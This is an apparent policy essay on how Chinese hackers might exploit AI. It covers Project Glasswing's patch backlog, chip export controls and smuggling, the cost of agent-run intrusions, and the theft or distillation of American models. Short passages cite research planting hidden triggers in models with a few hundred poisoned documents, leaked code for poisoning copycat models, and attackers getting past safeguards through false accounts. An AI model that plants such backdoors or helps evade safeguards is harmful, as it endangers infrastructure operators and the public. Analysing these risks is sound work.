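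Events in November 2026 gave such managers another reason to wait. At least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026), and the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the country. Officials said that neither hostile governments nor criminals had caused the outages. James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* that attempts to patch flaws that AI had found appear to have caused them. But The Cipher Brief reports that a software bug dating from July contributed to the failure of Microsoft 365, and that a flood of network traffic had destabilised ageing equipment before the halt to flights. Patching probably explains only some of the failures.

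Lohn also warned that patches can help attackers, because a patch reveals where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the software before and after the update, work out what the maintainers changed and build a tool to use against anyone who hasn't installed the update. They have done this for years, but AI shortens the time it takes. An American lead in finding flaws, and even in writing patches, could therefore give China a large supply of intrusion tools.

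An American lead in finding software flaws could also help attackers, because they can learn about a flaw from its patch. As American models find more flaws and maintainers patch them, organisations that update promptly become safer and all others become more exposed. If Chinese models would soon have found the same flaws anyway, publishing the patches adds little risk and protects many. If they would have missed the flaws for years, organisations that are slow to update may end up worse off. Volt Typhoon could benefit from those slow updates, since it has relied mostly on known weaknesses.

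There is little sign so far that attackers have benefited much. By November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws whose discovery it could credit to Anthropic, and it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Lindsay also notes that, by some measures, ransomware and other destructive attacks had declined in recent months. Lohn's warning remains plausible for the coming years, especially for organisations that take years to update their software.

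### What Project Glasswing repaired

Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a test of the claim that a lead gives defenders time to fix software. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before others had anything similar, starting with about fifty organisations that build or maintain widely used software. McGuire's seven months, counted from that date, ended in early November.

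Companies that own their code and employ plenty of engineers to fix it achieved a lot with their head start. Within about a month, the partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

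Anthropic also used the model to scan more than a thousand open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. By late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that about nine in ten were real, but only 62% deserved the serious rating.

Maintainers had patched only 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write patches. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. It also pointed out, fairly, that most of the usual 90-day disclosure period remained.

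Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, objected that Anthropic withheld the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unpatched flaw endangers people who use the software, but outsiders therefore have to take the largest numbers on trust.

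Later counts show that the backlog persisted beyond the start-up period. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of its open-source findings. He counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings in September. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. He also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

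By 9 November the number of findings had grown to 37,966 and the ledger showed 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. About 1,650 findings were duplicates. Maintainers of curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

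*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure of 217 as the project's result after seven months, but the ledger appears to cover only the open-source scan, not what Mozilla, Cloudflare and the other partners fixed in their own products. Some of the 37,966 findings are also trivial or wrong, so not all of them need fixing. Anthropic updates the ledger irregularly and probably undercounts fixes, and VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about software flaws. Still, even the higher September figure of 421 is under 2% of the findings at that time.

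McGuire hopes to add about eleven months to the original seven-month lead. If the ledger kept gaining 15 fixes every two months, the extra time would bring about eighty more. The true rate is surely higher, but the benefit of a longer lead still depends on how quickly developers can make repairs. McGuire's case for more time is therefore much stronger for a company like Mozilla, which makes repairs quickly, than for volunteer-run software, where repairs are very slow and paying for more maintainers might do more than another year of being ahead.

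### What patching leaves untouched

Even if every software flaw had a patch, patching would remove only part of the access that China already has. An update doesn't lock out hackers who sign in with a valid password, as Volt Typhoon's usually do, and some routers are too old to receive updates.

Patches would help more against the previously unknown flaws that investigators found after Lumen's warnings. When a large vendor fixes such a flaw, it can protect many customers at once, including some that could never have found it themselves. This is probably the clearest way an American lead would directly hinder Volt Typhoon.

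Lohn told the commission that most major past intrusions came from simple lapses, such as default passwords or logins that require only a password. An AI system could also search a network for these lapses and guide its owners through the repairs. Lohn thinks this maintenance takes no exceptional creativity, so a utility may not need a frontier model for it. But somebody has to run the system and act on the results. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, but a utility with one part-time technician can't do that alone.

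CISA does much of the work of helping such organisations. Lohn described the agency as understaffed after layoffs, uncertain of its leadership and disrupted by repeated shutdowns of its parent department. The agency best placed to turn a lead in AI into repairs was therefore already weakened when McGuire's seven months began. In *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, Ferren argues that the administration's preference for offensive operations won't reduce Chinese campaigns and has come just as American defences have deteriorated. A commentary in War on the Rocks is more favourable to the strategy's aims, but it also concludes that resilience and partnership with industry require capable public institutions.

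### A different conclusion from the same threat

Three of McGuire's colleagues at CFR, Ferren, Segal and Doshi, discuss the same intrusions with a different emphasis in *The Cyber Gap*, published in September 2026. They agree with him that AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders patch them, and that the American lead is only months. They also blame the United States for decades of insecure products, underinvestment and inconsistent policy. Their strategy has four parts.

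The government should first learn more about Chinese cyber campaigns. Ferren and colleagues would require large technology companies to share what they know, put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure, and circulate warnings in real time. Volt Typhoon's years of undetected access are the best argument for this, because even defenders with very good AI can't remove an intruder they haven't noticed.

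They also want to disrupt and deter Chinese operations through offensive cyber operations against the hackers' infrastructure, more court-approved takedowns and credible threats of sanctions. They include export controls as one possible penalty for continued aggression. McGuire wants the controls in place whatever China's hackers do, because he sees their purpose as slowing Chinese AI. The difference matters in bargaining, since a government can offer to lift a penalty if the other side's behaviour improves.

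To make networks easier to defend, the three would hold vendors liable for insecure products, use AI to harden software, and set and enforce minimum security standards for critical sectors. They would also rebuild federal capacity, without which they think none of the other measures can succeed. The programme includes AI as a tool for defenders, but most of its recommendations don't depend on further progress in AI.

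Segal admits that some of the programme's eighteen recommendations would burden industry, some would give the government powers that need careful oversight, and some risk retaliation from Beijing. Even if fully implemented, the programme is not expected to keep China out. It is meant to make intrusions harder and stop a single break-in from spreading to thousands of other victims. Old equipment and insecure software took decades to accumulate, and Congress is unlikely to fix the incentives behind them in a year.

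An advocate of racing can answer that the United States needs more time because repairs are slow. This is a good reply, and it is the point on which the two positions are most compatible. A longer lead would delay the day when Chinese hackers have much stronger tools, and it would give vendors an early look at flaws in widely used products. The proposals in *The Cyber Gap* cannot do either on their own.

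Yet a lead doesn't supply the sensors, staff or new equipment. The measures in *The Cyber Gap* would help against the access China has today, against Iranian hackers and against a future Chinese model as good as any American one. Without them, a lead loses much of its protective value. Anthropic hopes that a large advantage would deter aggression, but American companies were ahead in AI throughout Volt Typhoon's known campaign, and Ferren and colleagues find that American efforts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. A much larger lead might have more effect, but nobody has shown that it would.

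At most, the premises support a lead long enough for the repairs that Americans will actually make, not the largest possible lead. Each additional month has to be worth more than spending the same money and political effort on repairs. The lead may also be hard to keep. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged in July that the new Chinese model appeared to narrow the gap further. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, is worried about models that anyone can download, and suggests in CSET's *Chinese AI Models Narrow Cyber Gap With US Rivals* that they may soon find software flaws on their own. McGuire's answer is to restrict the technology that Chinese developers depend on, above all American chips.

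## The argument for restricting chip exports

Anyone can copy software or read about training methods, but few factories can make advanced AI chips, and American companies design the best ones. Supporters of export controls think this gives Washington a way to make Chinese hackers less dangerous. They expect a shortage of chips to slow the training of new Chinese models, limit how many copies of a model China can run, and make stolen weights less useful. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

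### What a shortage of chips would do

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips running together for weeks or months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number at about 25,000 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 100,000 for the largest American projects that followed. By 2030 a single model might need millions. A developer with too few chips must train a smaller model or take longer, and can run fewer experiments to find better methods. If export restrictions left Chinese developers short of chips, Chinese hackers would wait longer for a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

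Running a trained model also takes chips, so a country with few chips can run few copies at once. This would matter most if China wanted AI agents to attack thousands of networks on the same day.

A chip shortage limits some uses of stolen model weights more than others. Serving a stolen model to millions of customers takes an enormous number of chips, while a hacking team may need very few. China could therefore have too few chips to keep up in training models but still have plenty for hacking.

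### From the 2022 controls to the H200 sales

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, has expanded its limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them since October 2022, though unevenly, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in 2023 the US government banned exports of some of those too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

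In December 2025, President Trump loosened the restrictions by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip that Biden had blocked. A rule issued the next month let the Commerce Department consider such sales case by case, under extra security conditions, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Commerce approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies between December and May, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Exporters had asked to ship more than 3.4 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which released the figures in November, said that 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of them on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing. McGuire called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. That is the correct share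 of the chips approved, but most of those had apparently not been sent.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chip to China. So this major loosening of the rules has increased China's legal supply of chips only slightly.

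### Megaspeed, smuggling and rented chips

Chips can also reach China without a licence. In the largest current investigation, US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

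The Commerce Department had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025 federal agents inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed this in a joint statement, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

Nvidia says that it banned all sales to Megaspeed that same June. But five months later Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth roughly $787 million, into Malaysia, according to Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg. Stanciuc summarises Bloomberg's findings in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Nvidia had also given officials a figure for the chips Megaspeed had bought through other suppliers that was 50,000 too low. In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it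 had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. It's hard to see why Nvidia would mention this if it had already imposed a ban.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Chips that arrive in Malaysia may well stay there. The trade records don't prove that any went on to China, but they make it doubtful that Nvidia knew where all of Megaspeed's chips were.

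In another case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites the case as evidence that Chinese companies easily evade the controls. Megaspeed's GB300s cost about $45,000 each, and at that price $2.5 billion would buy about 55,000 chips, more than half the number that the largest American projects used at the time of CSIS's count. The actual number may be lower, because the value of the servers includes parts other than AI chips. Still, if the charge is accurate, the scheme could have supplied a large part of a serious training effort.

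Chinese companies have also had a legal way around the controls, because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

The government acted without the Senate in November, while the Megaspeed affair was in the news. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.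 Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need one too, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The bureau's reasons include "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", so the cyber argument for chip controls is now part of official policy.

The rule's strictness will depend on who decides the applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security will again review them case by case, as it did when it approved the 879,000 chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule. The rule also formally abolishes most of the unenforced Diffusion Rule, including its export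 classification for model weights.

### The size of the compute gap

In its essay, Anthropic treats compute as the main constraint on Chinese developers and cites two estimates of the gap with the United States. An analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans found that Huawei, China's best-known AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A separate study estimates that if the United States tightens its export restrictions, it will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

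Neither figure measures the chips China can use today. The Huawei figure excludes the American chips that Chinese companies already own or rent, and the elevenfold gap depends on export controls being tightened, which had not happened when Anthropic published the essay in May. The Huawei comparison also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, and including them would widen the gap.

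Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The gap in computing power is larger because the American chips are better. Nearly three fifths of China's chips were Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. The count omits smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. If all 879,000 approved chips had arrived, they would have added about a fifth to China's total.

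In the CSIS analysis, Barath Harithas argues that national chip totals matter less than how many chips China can concentrate in one laboratory. He estimates that by pooling domestic, smuggled and specially modified chips, China can already match a training project of 100,000 chips, and perhaps later ones of 300,000 to 500,000. He expects pooling to stop working once training a single model takes millions of chips. The controls would then have their greatest effect around 2030, which is late if the concern is the current threat to water utilities.

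The record so far suggests that a large lead in chips has given the United States only a fairly small lead in time. Chinese models were about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in mid-2026, despite the Americans' threefold lead in chips. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and thinks that stopping all three could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. That's possible but untested, because the controls have always had large gaps, and the Megaspeed affair suggests that these are hard to close.

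### What a thousand attacks would cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, cost $168. A thousand such runs would cost about

1,000 × $168 = $168,000,

which is less than the price of four of the GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported. Strictly speaking, the total depends on the average cost and not the median, so a few very long runs could push it up. The fastest run cost only about $50, according to Thesis9.

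The cost of the attacks gives a rough estimate of how many chips they would occupy. The median run took 15.4 hours, which makes the cost about $11 an hour. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, one run uses the equivalent of fewer than four chips, and a thousand simultaneous runs use fewer than 4,000. Several Chinese internet companies have each legally received about 10,000 H200s. The rental price is an assumption, and a Chinese model on Chinese chips might be much less efficient, but the estimate would have to be too low by a very large factor for a chip shortage to prevent an attack on this scale.

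Export controls can delay a capable Chinese model far more than they can limit attacks once China has one. Training takes so many chips that the United States can at least hope to deny China enough of them. But if chips are scarce once China has the model, Beijing can give its hackers priority over commercial users.

Even the November rule allows enough compute for a good deal of hacking. It applies only when a data centre, or a linked group of them, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as Morrison Foerster explain. An H200 is rated at a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. By the same rough arithmetic, that is enough for about 200 attacks at once. A threshold of this size makes sense for restricting training but would hardly hinder a hacking group, which could also rent through a front company.

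The $168 test price is a poor guide to what a real operation would cost. In the test, the model had a head start and no security team tried to stop it. AISI notes that it also faced no safeguards, though neither would a Chinese group using its own model. The price excludes training the model and paying the people who choose targets, hide the traffic and decide what to do with the access. Many attempts against alert defenders would fail, and a failure can expose the rest of the operation.

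If all this made each successful break-in a hundred times as expensive, a thousand of them would cost $16.8 million, about 2% of the value of Megaspeed's imports in November 2025. A state could easily pay that. It would more likely be limited by a shortage of skilled staff or by the difficulty of breaking in unnoticed.

Rationing chips would constrain hacking more if agents had to work continuously. Running one agent around the clock at $11 an hour would cost about $96,000 a year. Doing so for each of a thousand networks would cost about $96 million a year and occupy almost 4,000 chips. Prepositioning probably doesn't require continuous work, because Volt Typhoon's hackers do very little once they are inside a network, and an agent could run once a month to check a password. Rationing would more plausibly limit searches for unknown flaws in large amounts of software, since more copies of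 a model can examine more code.

AI research also uses many copies of a model at once. Anthropic expects models to do more and more of the work of building their successors, so a developer with more chips will in effect have more researchers. If so, limiting how many copies China can run would weaken Chinese hackers mainly by delaying their next model. This would also be true if China stole a model's weights, because hackers could use the model with a few thousand chips, but Chinese developers would need far more to use it for research.

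### The objections

The most important objection for cyber security is that more efficient training could weaken the controls. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and those short of chips have the strongest reason to look for them. Harithas expects China to seek algorithms that make American export controls less relevant. Anthropic argues that finding better methods takes many experiments, which also need compute, and that a developer with more chips gains more from each improvement. On this view, efficiency helps both sides and the Americans stay ahead.

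This is a good reply if the question is who has the best model, but hackers only need a model that is good enough for their target. Export controls can only delay China in training one, because the compute required falls as methods improve. China could stay two years behind the frontier for a decade and still have, early in that decade, a model that can break into a poorly defended waterworks.

Many critics say the controls will speed up Chinese chipmaking. If China could make enough good chips itself, American limits would no longer restrict its ability to train models, run them or use stolen weights. The objection therefore applies to hacking too, though over a longer period. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that Chinese factories still can't make advanced memory chips at scale and have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography,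 the technique used to make the most advanced chips.

Harithas is less confident. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC surprised experts in 2022 by making fairly advanced chips with older equipment, and Huawei reportedly has a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, with volume production planned for 2027. Harithas also thinks China may hide a breakthrough for a year or two. Even so, a factory takes years to build, and McGuire wants a window of about 18 months for repairs. Someone who supports the controls to secure that window can accept somewhat faster Chinese chipmaking more easily than someone who wants a permanent advantage.

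Beijing discourages purchases of American chips, which raises the question of what Washington's controls add. James reported in August that Chinese companies had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, and that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). According to Li, scrutiny by both governments kept deliveries negligible that summer even as more buyers obtained American licences (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

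Beijing keeps out some American chips itself, which reduces how much a US ban on direct sales can hinder Chinese hackers. The ban would make no difference to them if Beijing kept out every chip, but it admits some and could admit many more whenever its own supply fell short. Chinese companies also want the chips. One executive whose firm runs large data centres described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Beijing's import limits do little to weaken the case for controls on smuggling or on rented chips, since a chip in Malaysia can train a Chinese model without crossing China's border.

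The argument that selling chips keeps China dependent is mostly about trade. Sales bring American companies revenue, and Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips have less reason to buy from Huawei. Washington could also threaten to cut off the supply. But the executive quoted above dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, and Beijing's import limits suggest that it does not intend to become dependent.

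Keeping China dependent on American chips has another weakness as a defence against hacking. Washington can stop future sales, but it can't recall a model that a Chinese laboratory has already trained on the chips it bought, and those chips would keep working for years after sales stopped.

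## What China could gain by stealing or copying a model

A Chinese laboratory that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model might try to take one from an American company. Officials and companies use "theft" for at least four acts: copying a model's weights, learning how it was built, distilling it, and using it through false accounts. Some of these would help hackers attack infrastructure far more than others. There is plenty of evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but almost none that anyone has stolen the weights of one.

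### Four ways to take from an AI company

Someone who copies the weights gets the whole model. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that the thief could use it for cyberattacks right away. The thief could also train away its safeguards, and the company that built it couldn't see how the copy was used. The thief would need only some chips and engineers who can get the model running. But the copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, stealing the weights of the best American model on sale would give China its capabilities about seven months early.

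A company's training methods include the design of its models, the preparation of its data and the techniques for keeping thousands of chips working together. A rival that learns them still has to train its own model with its own chips and staff, and may get less out of the documents than the people who wrote them. Lohn gives the example of stolen designs for a chipmaking machine, which don't include the decades of experience needed to keep it running. He adds that companies now write down more of such experience so that AI agents can use it, which gives thieves more to take. Methods carry over from one model to the next, so stealing them could help a rival for years. A rival short of chips has a particular reason to copy them because, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the companies with the most compute have produced many of the field's main advances.

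Distillation copies some of a model's skills without a break-in. Besides training on a model's ordinary answers, according to CNAS, a developer can get the model to show its step-by-step reasoning and train on that, have it remove errors from existing data, or have it grade another model's attempts at hard problems. The copier needs a decent model to start from, chips to train it and researchers who know what to ask. Even after the American company closes its accounts, the copier keeps any skills it has gained, and other Chinese developers can distil them from its model.

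A false account only lets someone use a model. The user has to get past the company's safeguards and monitoring, and loses access when the company notices. This may still be enough for a single hacking campaign, as the 2025 attacks with Claude showed. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so Chinese users buy access from resellers known as "transfer stations". According to CNAS, the top reseller of Claude has made more than 50,000 sales, and another service, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its running expenses. Some customers want help with ordinary work such as coding or translation. Distillers use the same resellers, and their questions reach the American company mixed in with everyone else's.

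### From a water utility to an AI company

Volt Typhoon's record is poor evidence that China can or will steal weights. The group's long stays in American networks show skill and suggest that it wants to be able to disrupt them in a war, but many of its victims had weak defences and it usually took little besides passwords. To steal weights, hackers would have to break into a company that expects to be a target and send out a very large file before anyone stopped them. Preparing to cut off a city's water also isn't evidence that they want a model.

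The record is some evidence that Chinese state hackers could get inside an AI company. The previously unknown flaws that investigators found after Lumen's warnings were mostly in products for administering many machines at once, and AI companies probably use such products too. Mahmood cites Salt Typhoon instead, which is better evidence because those hackers broke into large phone companies and took the data they had come for. Still, nobody has shown publicly that either group has tried to steal model weights, and Beijing could assign that job to other hackers.

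### The evidence on theft

China's record of industrial espionage is more relevant. Lohn cites Operation Aurora, in which hackers stole intellectual property from American technology giants in 2009. Those companies were more like today's AI companies than a water utility is. Lohn thinks AI companies may be vulnerable because many are young, have little experience with skilled spies and make money by giving huge numbers of people access to their products.

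The best-documented theft of AI technology involved an insider. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. While working at Google in 2022 and 2023, he took more than two thousand pages on its methods, including how it runs its AI data centres, but no model weights. Mahmood says an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers prompted the thefts. Ding boasted in a Chinese chat group of his experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to copy and improve it.

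Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. He notes that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, where the law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. The figure is a rough guide to how many people Beijing could pressure and doesn't measure how many have given in. Lohn, by contrast, thinks American policies that drove foreign researchers away helped China recruit them.

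A Chinese espionage group also targeted OpenAI employees with personalised, deceptive emails, according to Mahmood. Citing a 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI, he also says industry insiders believe that hostile states regularly steal frontier weights. Such beliefs are much weaker evidence than a documented case.

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief might leave no trace. The distillation campaigns may be better evidence against such a theft. *28.8 Million Queries* (Hoefer, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba sent Claude 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 false accounts between April and June. A company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to go to so much trouble. Chinese intelligence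 could still have stolen a model and kept it from Chinese companies.

### China's mixed motives

Lohn thinks China and the United States are racing toward different goals. American companies want to build the most capable systems, whatever the cost, while Chinese companies mostly try to get their models widely used by giving away ones that are cheap and good enough. A company with that strategy doesn't need the best American model. Beijing also blocks American AI services and discourages purchases of American chips. Lohn suspects Beijing fears depending on technology that Washington could cut off in a crisis, and distrusts models that might contain their makers' political views or hidden triggers.

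The fear of triggers is reasonable. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger in a model. Leaked Anthropic code also contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy Claude. Hackers might use a stolen model anyway, but a general would have good reason to hesitate before building one into a weapons system.

Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, when the best models began to give hackers a practical advantage. Anthropic was also withholding Mythos Preview when he testified in April, so stealing the model was the only way for China to find out what it could do. Covino and Delaney go further in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* and call unreleased models the real risk to American interests.

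Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind the American models on sale, and an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it. Stealing the weights on the day the company finishes would gain China ten months, compared with seven if it stole them on release day. Keeping a dangerous model private prevents hackers from using it through false accounts and developers from distilling it, but it also makes the weights more valuable to steal.

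An AI company's list of unpatched software flaws may be even more tempting to someone planning to attack infrastructure. Lohn mentions these backlogs as another reason to target the companies. Using such a list takes few or no chips. The backlog from Anthropic's open-source scan was still growing in November, and Volt Typhoon could do a lot with a few dozen serious flaws from it.

### How much Chinese companies have distilled

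Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 false accounts, to the three laboratories using internet addresses and other account data. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic didn't list hacking among the targeted skills, but an AI agent that breaks into networks relies on all three. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

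CNAS puts the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The estimate comes from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who assumed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that each exchange ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. CNAS compares it with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that caused a stir in early 2025. To fine-tune R1, meaning to train it to imitate good answers, DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even if the three companies had shared the tokens from Claude, each would have had more than this by "orders of magnitude". With equal shares, each would have had

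150 billion ÷ 3 ÷ 6.4 billion ≈ 8 times as much at the low end, and

400 billion ÷ 3 ÷ 6.4 billion ≈ 21 times as much at the high end.

That is about one order of magnitude, and two would be a factor of 100. The shares were also far from equal. The figures below combine Anthropic's count for each company with Lambert's assumption.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
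|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, took less data from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but MiniMax took enough to matter. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, so the true totals are probably higher. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per query, Alibaba's 28.8 million queries would be 288 to 720 billion tokens, more than the other three companies combined on either estimate.

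Distillation doesn't replace the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens at that stage for V3, the model it built R1 on, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. All 16 million exchanges would total 1% to 3% of that. A token of Claude's reasoning is far more useful for training than a token from an average web page, but the developer still needs a capable model to start from.

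The US government made broader accusations in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not say that Beijing had ordered the campaigns. They described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development.

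Some details of the advisory can't be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Another list, for Moonshot, includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 came too late to affect K3. Anthropic had also switched Fable 5 off worldwide for part of the short time between the two releases. These problems weaken the agencies' claim to know how much the distillation campaigns contributed to each Chinese model, but they cast little doubt on the campaigns themselves, which several American companies have reported independently.

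### Why nobody has measured the gain

To measure what distillation adds, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders can't do this, according to CNAS, because they don't have the original model, the developer's own data or the distilled data, which is scattered among several American companies. Each training run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to next year's methods.

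Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. This could be because coding and science are easier to copy through distillation, or because Chinese developers focused their limited compute on the skills that customers pay for.

Mahmood sees a sign of distillation in the steady gap between American and Chinese models, which has stayed at a few months for years. He thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady pattern. But Chinese developers also read published research and study American products, which might keep them a fairly constant distance behind.

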